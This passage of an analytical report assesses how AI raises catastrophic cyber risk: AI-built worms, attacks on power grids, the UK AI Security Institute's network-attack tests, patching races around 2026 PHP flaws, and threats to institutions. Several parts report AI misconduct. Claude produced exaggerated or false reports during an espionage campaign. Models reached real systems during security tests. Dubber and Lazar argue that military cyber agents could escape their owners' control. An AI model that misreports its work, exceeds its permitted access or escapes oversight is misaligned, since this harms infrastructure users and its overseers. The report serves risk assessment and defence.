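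Nobody can impose such protections on a model that people have already downloaded. Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos would reach their level, and they cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a similar gap for hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so that gap would have brought open models to about its level in October or November 2026. An average gap across many tests may not hold for a task as demanding as writing an elite exploit. Still, the scenario that the median expert expected in 2031 may already have arrived, and a trial with moderately skilled hackers would test whether it has.

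Some reviewers of the study thought that other kinds of worm might do comparable harm without elite exploits, so waiting for proof of such exploits could also be a mistake. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers have built an AI-driven prototype that spread by itself across a test network using known flaws. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* adds that the prototype does not depend on any single weakness. If such worms could do as much damage as NotPetya, unpatched old flaws would matter as much as the new ones that AI finds.

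## For which catastrophes is running the operation the hardest step?

Running the operation is probably the hardest step in an attack that has to disable many separate physical systems at once and keep them disabled. The best-studied example is a week-long blackout across much of the United States. The makers of a worm only have to release it, but attackers trying to keep a large power grid down would have to succeed against many companies with different equipment and staff. A new software flaw would help with only part of that work.

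AI might do much of the remaining work too. By December 2026, AI models could break into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. How much this adds to the danger depends on how closely a large operation resembles that test.

### A $100 billion attack on the American power grid

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (van der Merwe, 2026) estimates that a cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

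The best-known such attack cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian electricity customers for up to six hours in 2015. A rough comparison gives a similar ratio:

- 100 million people × 168 hours ≈ 17 billion person-hours
- 225,000 customers × 6 hours ≈ 1.4 million customer-hours

The first figure is about 12,000 times the second. One customer can be a whole household, which would lower the ratio, but many customers got their power back in less than six hours, which would raise it.

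The damage estimate works out to $1,000 for each person affected, a little over half of what the average American produces in a week. In bad weather, a much smaller blackout might cost as much. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, about 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the storm's cost at $80 billion to $130 billion. That includes damage from the cold, such as burst pipes, so it overstates the cost of the power cuts. The state also counted 246 deaths, about five times the number in California's definition of a catastrophe, and many of those were from the cold.

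Accidents have blacked out tens of millions of people, but not for a week. The North American blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people, and most had power again within two days. A joint American and Canadian inquiry estimated the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. GovAI judges that cyberattacks on the grid causing $10 billion of damage are "qualitatively easier" than those causing $100 billion. By the inquiry's highest estimate, the 2003 blackout did $10 billion of damage without lasting a week.

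The grid study concludes that attackers are limited by their operational capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. It found no single technical bottleneck, whereas Halstead and Righetti's study of worms found one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of targets matters so much. Suppose an attacker has to get into 50 companies, and each break-in has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then warns all the others. If these chances are independent, the attacker gets into all 50 unnoticed with probability

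0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

With 100 companies the chance is 0.6%. If the attacker cut the risk of discovery to 1% per company by being more careful, the chances would rise to 61% and 37%. An extra stock of flaws would make little difference here unless it made the break-ins harder to notice. The calculation understates the attacker's chances if many of the companies share software or a supplier, because one success may then carry over to others. It also understates them if the attack can still work after several targets drop out.

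### What GovAI concludes for AI policy

GovAI considers the $100 billion scenario a poor basis for requiring costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably create more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to do it without AI, and the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside an active conflict. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

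The point about low-skilled attackers concerns which danger AI companies should be warned of first. It gives them a reason to test for other dangers, but a grid attack by such people would still be possible and harmful. The point about leading states assumes peace, since a government could decide differently during a war. States one level down, such as Iran and North Korea, are harder to judge. They have fewer resources than the leading powers, so AI could add more to what they can do, and fear of retaliation may restrain them less.

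GovAI suggests that $10 billion attacks might be a better basis for deciding when AI companies need stronger safeguards. That fits how the risk is likely to grow, because an attacker who gains capacity step by step could cause a regional blackout long before a national one. But a threshold based on property damage, like California's, could miss much of the harm, since blackouts cost money mostly by stopping work.

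### What operational capacity consists of

RAND introduced the five levels of operational capacity in a 2024 report on how AI companies can prevent the theft of their models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so there is no sharp gap between a strong level 3 operation and a weak level 4 one.

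The levels rank operations rather than attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full definitions, under which a skilled group making a low-priority attack may be working only at level 2. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, while level 5 covers only the handful they care about most. A state that could black out a country is therefore unlikely to have many such operations ready at once.

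Labour is the easiest part of the scale to compare with AI. A typical level 3 operation, with ten people working for four months, takes about three person-years. A level 4 operation takes 100 person-years, and a level 5 operation lasting three years takes 3,000. If AI agents can do skilled work cheaply, a criminal gang could soon have as much labour as a foreign intelligence service has today.

The gang would still lack a state's spies, its legal cover, and the infrastructure and access it builds up over decades. In its 2024 report, RAND considered 38 ways to steal an AI model and judged eight probably infeasible below level 4. In the workshop for the 2026 report, experts consistently ranked human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and placing an agent on the staff, as the highest-priority threat. Both reports are about theft, and sabotaging a power grid requires a different mix of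 skills, but they show that much of a state's capacity lies outside software.

Level 3 is a partial exception because it also includes insiders, who may have little money or expertise but already have access to the organisation. An insider with a capable AI model could combine that access with expert labour. RAND's scale is not well suited to describing such a person because it assigns one level to a whole operation.

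### Why cyberattacks have disappointed as weapons

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations usually achieve less than governments hope because attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn how the target works, so the attack may do little damage or go wrong. A more damaging attack usually takes longer to prepare and is more likely to be discovered or have unintended effects. Keeping tight control also takes time and limits the damage the attacker can attempt.

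Maschmeyer tested the argument on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and found that the trade-off limited the strategic value of all five. Two of them were attacks on the power supply. The first, in December 2015, hit three regional electricity companies and caused the six-hour outage. The second, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both. Power Magazine, a trade publication, cites the attacks as proof that adversaries can and will cause real outages. They do prove that, but the outages lasted only a few hours, even though the attacker was a skilled state already fighting its neighbour.

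NotPetya, another of the five operations, did far more damage than the blackouts, but its makers lost control of it. Maschmeyer asks whether cyberattacks help governments get what they want, and an attack can fail at that and still cause a catastrophe. His evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the threat from a carefully aimed attack on a power grid than the threat from an attack whose makers do not care where the damage falls.

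Five operations in one conflict are also a small sample. The public record may leave out the best ones, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. Secrecy is more likely to hide espionage than blackouts, however, because people notice when the power goes out. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026. It also quotes a senior energy official, Alexander Fitzsimmons, who says that the grid's expansion is giving adversaries more to attack.

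AI could ease Maschmeyer's trade-off by speeding up preparation. Whether it also eases the other two limits depends on how well a model can predict what will happen in an unfamiliar system and avoid detection while studying it.

### Can AI run the operation as well?

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation. The campaign succeeded in only a few cases. Claude's reports were sometimes exaggerated or false, so the attackers had to check its work.

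The campaign shows that an AI model could attack many organisations at once a year before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. A state was behind the campaign, so it does not show that AI had replaced a state's resources. Partial success is also more useful in spying than in a coordinated blackout, since a spy who gets into three of 30 organisations still has three sets of secrets.

The UK's AI Security Institute has since measured how well models can carry out a break-in from beginning to end. It builds simulated networks and gives a model a goal but no instructions for reaching it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results for the institute's two earlier networks, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results for Zero Energy, its newest and hardest network.

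| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (company with stronger defences) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
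| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier company network, the range had no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took no more than about 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models.

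Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company.

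The conditions matter to different degrees. Switching off the safeguards was a reasonable way to measure what the models can do, because safeguards do not restrain someone who steals a model or downloads an equally good one. The setup error makes the exact success rate less reliable. The absence of defenders matters most for a large operation, because a model that nobody is watching can make any number of mistakes without being stopped. The AI Security Institute has said of its test networks in general that they lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

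*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the tasks on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in all the tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evasion tasks it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If evasion has improved so little, AI has made each break-in easier without doing much to help an attacker stay unnoticed in 50 companies. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which this evaluation did not cover, may do better.

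Twelve successes in twelve runs are also weaker evidence about a large campaign than they seem. They are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, and all twelve runs were against the same network. Companies' networks differ, so a model that always succeeds against one might fail completely against another.

Breaking into 300 networks like Zero Energy at $168 each would cost about $50,000, a twentieth of the budget for a level 3 operation. Even if defended networks cost ten times as much to break into, the total would be about half that budget. Money and expert labour may therefore stop being the main limits on how many organisations a group can attack at once.

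Progress has also been faster than the institute expected. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Conclusions about what AI cannot do in an operation may therefore become outdated within months.

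### Attackers already use AI for the operation

Real attacks in late 2026 suggest that AI is helping attackers more with running operations than with finding new flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in, often with cheap open-weight models. The NCSC says that AI has made attackers faster, more persistent and able to attack on a larger scale, but that the weaknesses they exploit are not new and the tools give a typical attacker no new capability.

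Martin noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) that exploitation had not risen in step with discoveries by early November. The agents' success with old weaknesses may be one reason, because an attacker who can easily try known methods against thousands of organisations has less need of a new one.

AI models have behaved similarly in security tests. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during such tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as exposed login details. If this pattern holds for larger attacks, fixing every newly discovered flaw would remove only part of the danger from AI.

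### What remains scarce

Attackers who want to damage or stop physical equipment need to know how a particular plant works. Power stations and waterworks differ in age, design and settings, and much of the information attackers need is not public. A model usually cannot practise on a copy of a power station, as it can with a program. Mythos Preview succeeded three times against Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system. That is only one simulation, though, and a mistake in a real plant could reveal the attack or make it fail. AI may help attackers learn faster from stolen documents, so knowledge of particular plants is likely to become less scarce over time.

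Timing is a separate difficulty, because an attack on many targets has to take effect at about the same moment, before defenders can warn each other. Access gained a year earlier may have disappeared because a company replaced a machine or noticed the intrusion. States deal with this by getting in early and waiting. In February 2024 American security agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure organisations for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. If AI could regain lost access within hours, a state would have less need to prepare years ahead, and defenders would have fewer chances to discover the plan. The Zero Energy result makes regaining access this quickly more plausible for ordinary company networks than for the equipment that runs a plant.

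AI does not directly make states more willing to attack. A government that blacked out much of the United States would risk a military response, and GovAI gives this as the main reason the most capable states have not tried. States are less restrained about small attacks and during a war. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, reports that Iranian hackers shut down a minor British power plant for several days during the Iran war, with little damage, and that water plants in 12 American states faced significant attacks in the same period. These cases suggest that some states will attack infrastructure but try to keep the attacks too small to bring severe retaliation.

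AI could also weaken the fear of retaliation by making attackers harder to identify. When many groups use the same models and tools, investigators have fewer distinctive habits by which to tell them apart. But a government planning a catastrophic attack could not count on staying anonymous, because the victim would put enormous effort into identifying it and would probably consider the political situation as well as the technical evidence.

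An example with invented numbers shows whose gain in ability would add the most risk. Suppose the leading states together have a 90% chance of being able to carry out a huge grid attack in a given year and a 1% chance of wanting to, while terrorist groups have a 0.1% chance of being able to and a 50% chance of wanting to. The risk is then 0.9% from the states and 0.05% from the terrorists. If AI made both groups more capable, raising the states' chance of being able to attack to 100% would increase the risk from them only to 1%, but raising the terrorists' chance to 10% would increase the risk from them a hundredfold, to 5%. A model that found flaws but could not run the operation would leave both risks almost unchanged.

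The example supports GovAI's doubt that AI would change much for leading states. It also shows why the conclusion about weaker groups depends on their lacking operational capacity, which agents such as GPT-6.2 Astra might begin to supply. In NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could be serious and still cause far less than $100 billion in damage.

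### The case that military AI agents are a global threat

Fear of retaliation would offer little protection against a weapon that had escaped its owner's control. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that governments are likely to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and that losing control of one could cause a catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as an event that causes enormous losses, a large part of which often can't be measured in money, and place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale.

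Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why governments would want such agents. States could pressure an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water supplies, so they would design the agents from the start to attack infrastructure. A state could also use an agent as a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership or cuts it off from the internet. This might appeal especially to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition could push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

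Dubber and Lazar also argue that losing control would be worse with software than with a physical weapon, because a software agent could copy itself and operate from many places at once, while an autonomous drone runs out of fuel and ammunition and a person can destroy it. Such a loss of control could happen well before anyone builds an AI more intelligent than people, so they criticise AI safety researchers for concentrating on superintelligence and military ethicists for concentrating on "killer robots".

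When they wrote in June 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought the weakest link was the agent's ability to decide for itself how to achieve its final goal in a messy real network. The argument has since become stronger on two points. The models that beat Zero Energy have shown much of that ability under test conditions, and models have reached real systems during security tests, which shows that developers do not always keep agents where they intend.

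Other parts of the dead-hand scenario remain doubtful. A dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes it will work. A state that proves it has access to a rival's power grid prompts the rival to find and remove that access, a problem nuclear missiles do not have. Governments also have reason to fear an agent that might attack their own infrastructure, as NotPetya hit Russian companies. And the most capable AI models need far more computing power than an ordinary office machine provides, so a runaway agent could not spread as freely as a worm unless it kept finding suitable computers or ran on a much smaller model.

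An escaped agent would also be limited by the shortage of knowledge about particular plants, although it could keep working on the problem for as long as it survived. Without a commander who feared retaliation, it might attack when no government would. The probability of such an escape is very hard to estimate because it depends on secret military programmes and there are no past cases.

Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping such agents out of the hands of rogue groups, developing defences against them, and investing in backups that do not depend on computers. Such backups have worked on a small scale. In December 2015, Ukrainian crews restored power within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand.

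## Can defenders fix flaws faster than attackers use them?

Defenders moved fast enough, with some luck, to prevent mass break-ins in the biggest software emergencies of autumn 2026. But they are getting slower at installing routine fixes. The typical organisation in Verizon's latest data took 43 days to install a fix, up from 32 a year earlier.

Finding a flaw can lower the risk as well as raise it. A defender who fixes a flaw can "deny it to attackers forever", as Bruce Schneier writes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. Otherwise, a criminal or a spy agency might have discovered it years later. But an unfixed flaw is more dangerous once somebody has found it, because the details can leak and a model that found it once will probably find it again for someone else.

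### From discovery to an installed fix

AI now produces reports of flaws faster than people can check them. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week but only 64 proposed code changes, across 19 projects. It also warns that overworked maintainers have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors does this work for the programming language PHP. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) says the team gives no verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem.

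In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw at first tells only the software's maker and usually keeps it secret for about 90 days. This works best if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. That was a fair assumption when few people had the skill to look, but it is weaker when many people can use similar models to search the same code. Makers of widely used software also like to warn their largest users early, and each extra person who knows about the flaw could leak it.

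Writing a patch takes time because a change that fixes one flaw can break something else. Schneier is less confident that AI can repair flaws as easily as it finds them, since a repair needs broader testing and understanding.

Installation is often the slowest stage because owners have to learn that they have the software, get the right update and test it. When an urgent PHP patch came out in October, many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and how to tell that the update had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Some old devices have no team to update them, and some cannot take updates. One of Schneier's readers said that safety-critical systems must go through a heavy approval process before any change, and expected reform of that process to take years.

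### How fast each side moves

The US agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which are the most urgent to fix. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on this list that affected them. They also had nearly 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier, which probably explains part of the slowdown. The median fix time of 43 days presumably covers only completed fixes, because a median for all the flaws couldn't be calculated if three quarters were still at least partly open. Tenable sells tools for managing such flaws and supplied some of Verizon's data, so it benefits if the problem looks urgent.

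Attackers' speed varies far more than defenders'.

| Flaw | First known attack or attempt |
|---|---|
| PHP, October 2026 | Four days before the patch |
| Java, November 2026 | Within two days of the patch (attempts only) |
| BeyondTrust, February 2026 | Within four days of the announcement |
| Median flaw newly listed by VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Listed 80 days after publication |

An organisation that installed every fix on day 43 would have been in time for more than half of the flaws on VulnCheck's list, if attacks began when VulnCheck listed them. Attacks usually begin earlier, so the real margin is smaller. It would have been far too late for the other three, which were among the flaws attackers wanted most.

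### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two critical flaws in PHP, which most websites use, severely tested the whole process. An outside audit had found one of them in 2024, but nobody then knew how an attacker could use it to take over a server. The PHP security team decides by consensus, and its members feared that any fix would break other people's software. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of the language's development, later called this "a structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*) and asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

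In August 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif, working within Patch the Planet, used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw in PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that another firm, Wiz, independently found this flaw and a second one. Calif's team turned one of the two, an old bug, into working exploits in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. AI's main contribution here was to show that a known bug was dangerous. Other software projects have probably also set bugs aside because nobody could see how to exploit them, and some of those decisions may now be wrong.

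For the next two months, a group of companies worked in secret with PHP's maintainers to prepare fixes for the largest web hosts, so that much of the internet would be protected before the public learned of the flaws. But Amazon recorded the first attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Jacobson (2026), in *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*, writes that word had leaked. The early attackers may have learned the details that way or found the flaws themselves.

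PHP released the patch on 21 October, and its foundation published information earlier than planned. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the earlier cooperation a model in some ways but says it broke down "at the moment of truth". Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they updated. Wikipedia suspended some services, as did Japanese banks and airlines.

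Attackers reacted within minutes of the announcement. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before it and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The count passed a million by the next day. By then, German, Dutch and Japanese officials had still seen no successful attempts, according to Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. By 26 October, one Dutch laboratory's decoy servers and monitoring network had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks had meanwhile withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

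The confirmed harm remained small. CISA confirmed that day that some attacks had worked, and three days later the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six. The worst reported case was a suspected Chinese campaign that, according to another firm, Dream, broke into 24 firewalls. Two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, where Dream thinks the attackers probably still had access. On the other 22, the attackers only left themselves a way to return. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, notes that CISA declined to comment on Dream's report.

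Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits both the secrecy, which largely held, and luck. The flaws were hard to exploit, and most attackers would have needed to adapt their code to each kind of system. AI is weakening that protection. One researcher said his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, and Trail of Bits said it had an unpublished one that worked on ordinary servers. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, that defenders have always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" to give them time, and that this gap is closing.

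The October patch did not fix all of PHP's critical flaws. Two days after its release, someone publicly disclosed another one. PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026), so attackers had known about the flaw for almost four weeks. Later that day, PHP released patches for seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria points out that old home routers and office equipment also contain PHP, though he considers those devices low-risk as long as they are not exposed to the internet.

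### Who gains in the long run?

Whether AI eventually favours defenders depends largely on how many fixes people install. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued in 2019 that when attackers and defenders both increase their effort, attackers benefit if overall effort is low and defenders benefit if it is high. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but software that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws, so a thorough defender can eventually find nearly all of them.

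An invented example shows how this works and where it fails. A program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, *p*, independently of each other, and an organisation installs a share *s* of the fixes. The expected number of flaws that attackers know and the organisation has left open is

100 × *p* × (1 − *s* × *p*).

Better AI raises *p* for both sides.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Every fix installed | 90% of fixes installed | Half of fixes installed |
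|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

In this model, as AI improves and both sides find more flaws, an organisation that installs every fix becomes less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and much safer after that. Only organisations that install more than half of the fixes reach the safer stage. The model leaves out the new flaws that come with new code. It also leaves out the advantage defenders gain by searching first with the same tools as attackers, since they would then tend to find the flaws that attackers were about to find.

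Schneier's essay, which he presents as optimistic, mainly describes organisations like those in the first column. He expects AI to favour defenders for new software, because developers will be able to find and fix most flaws before release. For older software, he expects attackers to have an opening until AI can write reliable fixes and customers install them quickly, and to concentrate on any products that cannot be fixed. His argument therefore implies a dangerous interim, but he does not estimate its length. Even in his best case, attackers continue to deceive people and steal passwords.

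Many organisations look more like the last column. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe these "trailing-edge organizations" as relying on old software, having few security staff and installing fixes late or never. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such neglect could make financial sense while skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets. Murphy and Stone argue that AI removes this protection by making each additional attack cheaper, and that these organisations will probably invest more only after suffering serious damage.

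The survey figure may overstate the problem, because a small firm with no written policy may have automatic updates switched on. Many small firms also rent their websites from hosting companies, which can install a fix for thousands of customers at once. The PHP coordinators took advantage of this by going to the largest hosts first. Fixes by hosting companies don't help a factory or clinic that runs its own ageing equipment.

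Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, expects a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". He also said that Cloudflare already knew of more severe flaws in other critical software. TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) also cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which said that nearly a quarter of all known flaws had come to light in 2026. Cloudflare sells protection against attacks that exploit such flaws, and nobody knows how many old flaws remain, so Prince's estimate is an informed guess.

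### How long is the defenders' head start?

AI companies can give defenders their strongest models first, but the advantage lasts only until attackers get models that are as good. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber skills, so the advantage lasts roughly that long at most.

In the PHP case, about two months passed between the discovery in August and the patch in October. Adding Verizon's median of 43 days for installation gives a little over 100 days. With a lead of 180 to 210 days, defenders would have roughly 80 to 110 days to find the flaw. Half of the organisations would still be installing the fix, or not even trying to, when the lead began to shrink.

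That is enough for one flaw that dozens of companies treat as an emergency, but far too little for all the flaws. Almost seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, more than 90% of the findings in its public ledger were still open or unaccounted for. Several people in GovAI's survey had doubted that even a planned four-month head start would be enough.

Attackers may not have to wait for open models if they can steal a closed one or get around its safeguards. Dream found signs that the hackers in its PHP case had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Its findings do not show how much the models contributed, but most of the break-ins happened on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch.

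Defenders also get a new head start with each stronger model. They could keep a permanent lead if they fixed the flaws found with each model before attackers had an equally capable one. At present, some of those flaws are still unfixed when the next model arrives.

### What haste costs

A series of failures in November 2026 suggested that faster patching also carries risks. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

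The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That explanation covers only the NSA, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. Several large failures in one week can be a coincidence. Still, the NSA case shows that repairs can disrupt even an organisation with extensive security expertise. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update also cost far more than any known damage from the PHP or Java flaws.

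Testing an update before installing it is often sensible, even though it gives attackers more time. Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and two weeks of testing would catch the fault. Skipping the test then costs $10,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $5 million, installing the update without testing is worthwhile only when the chance of such an attack during those two weeks is above 0.2%.

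Google saw attacks anywhere in the world on only 0.23% of the flaws published in early 2026, so for most flaws the chance that a particular organisation is attacked within two weeks is far lower. For a flaw like PHP's, on a server facing the internet, it could easily be higher. A company that rushes every update would take on many small risks of an outage to avoid a danger from a few flaws. As the number of reports grows, those few become harder to identify in time.

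### A danger that may rise and then fall

For the largest disasters, the slowest organisations matter more than the typical one. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it, and NotPetya 105 days after. Both delays are longer than today's median patching time of 43 days. A worm needs only enough unpatched machines to spread, and AI-found flaws give it more chances to find them. The variety of PHP systems made mass attacks difficult in October, but attacks on a flaw that works the same way on millions of machines would not face that obstacle.

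If Prince is roughly right, AI-found flaws will add the most risk over the next couple of years. After that, the added risk should fall for organisations that install fixes, but last much longer wherever old equipment stays in use. It could stay high everywhere if AI also writes large amounts of insecure new code.

The invented example of two entry routes, from the opening discussion of marginal contribution, shows how far this could move a ranking. Removing every flaw cut the risk by 25% when the chance of a usable flaw was 0.5. If that chance rises to 0.9, the cut would be 38%. If it later falls to 0.1, the cut would be only 6%. Deception would then account for nearly all the remaining risk, even though employees had become no easier to deceive.

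## Could attacks on institutions do more harm than attacks on software?

Attacks on institutions could probably do more harm than attacks on software, because a society that loses its courts, elections or free press also loses its means of correcting other disasters. It is much less certain how likely AI makes such attacks. Chatbots have changed people's minds in experiments, but the best field test found little effect in ordinary use, and nobody has yet used AI to seize a country.

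### Why the harm could be greater

From 1959 to 1961, famine killed an estimated 15 million to 55 million people in China, far more than all known cyberattacks combined. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those figures, and people who told the truth risked punishment. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines like this do not happen in functioning democracies, where newspapers and opposition parties force the government to respond.

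Institutions also limit the damage from attacks on software. A warning like CISA's about the Java flaw works only if the agency has staff to issue it and people believe it. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes declining cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the November 2026 midterm elections. An enemy who could weaken cooperation in this way would make many later attacks more damaging.

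The harm can also last much longer. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years. If losing democracy had the opposite effect, a country with a $1 trillion economy would be losing $200 billion a year by the end of that period. If the loss grew evenly, it would total about $2.5 trillion, or 250 times the usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya. Other economists find smaller effects, but even a tenth of this total would exceed GovAI's upper limit for damage from a worm, and the total excludes loss of life and freedom.

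Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost their supporters. The fear about AI is that it could make supporters unnecessary.
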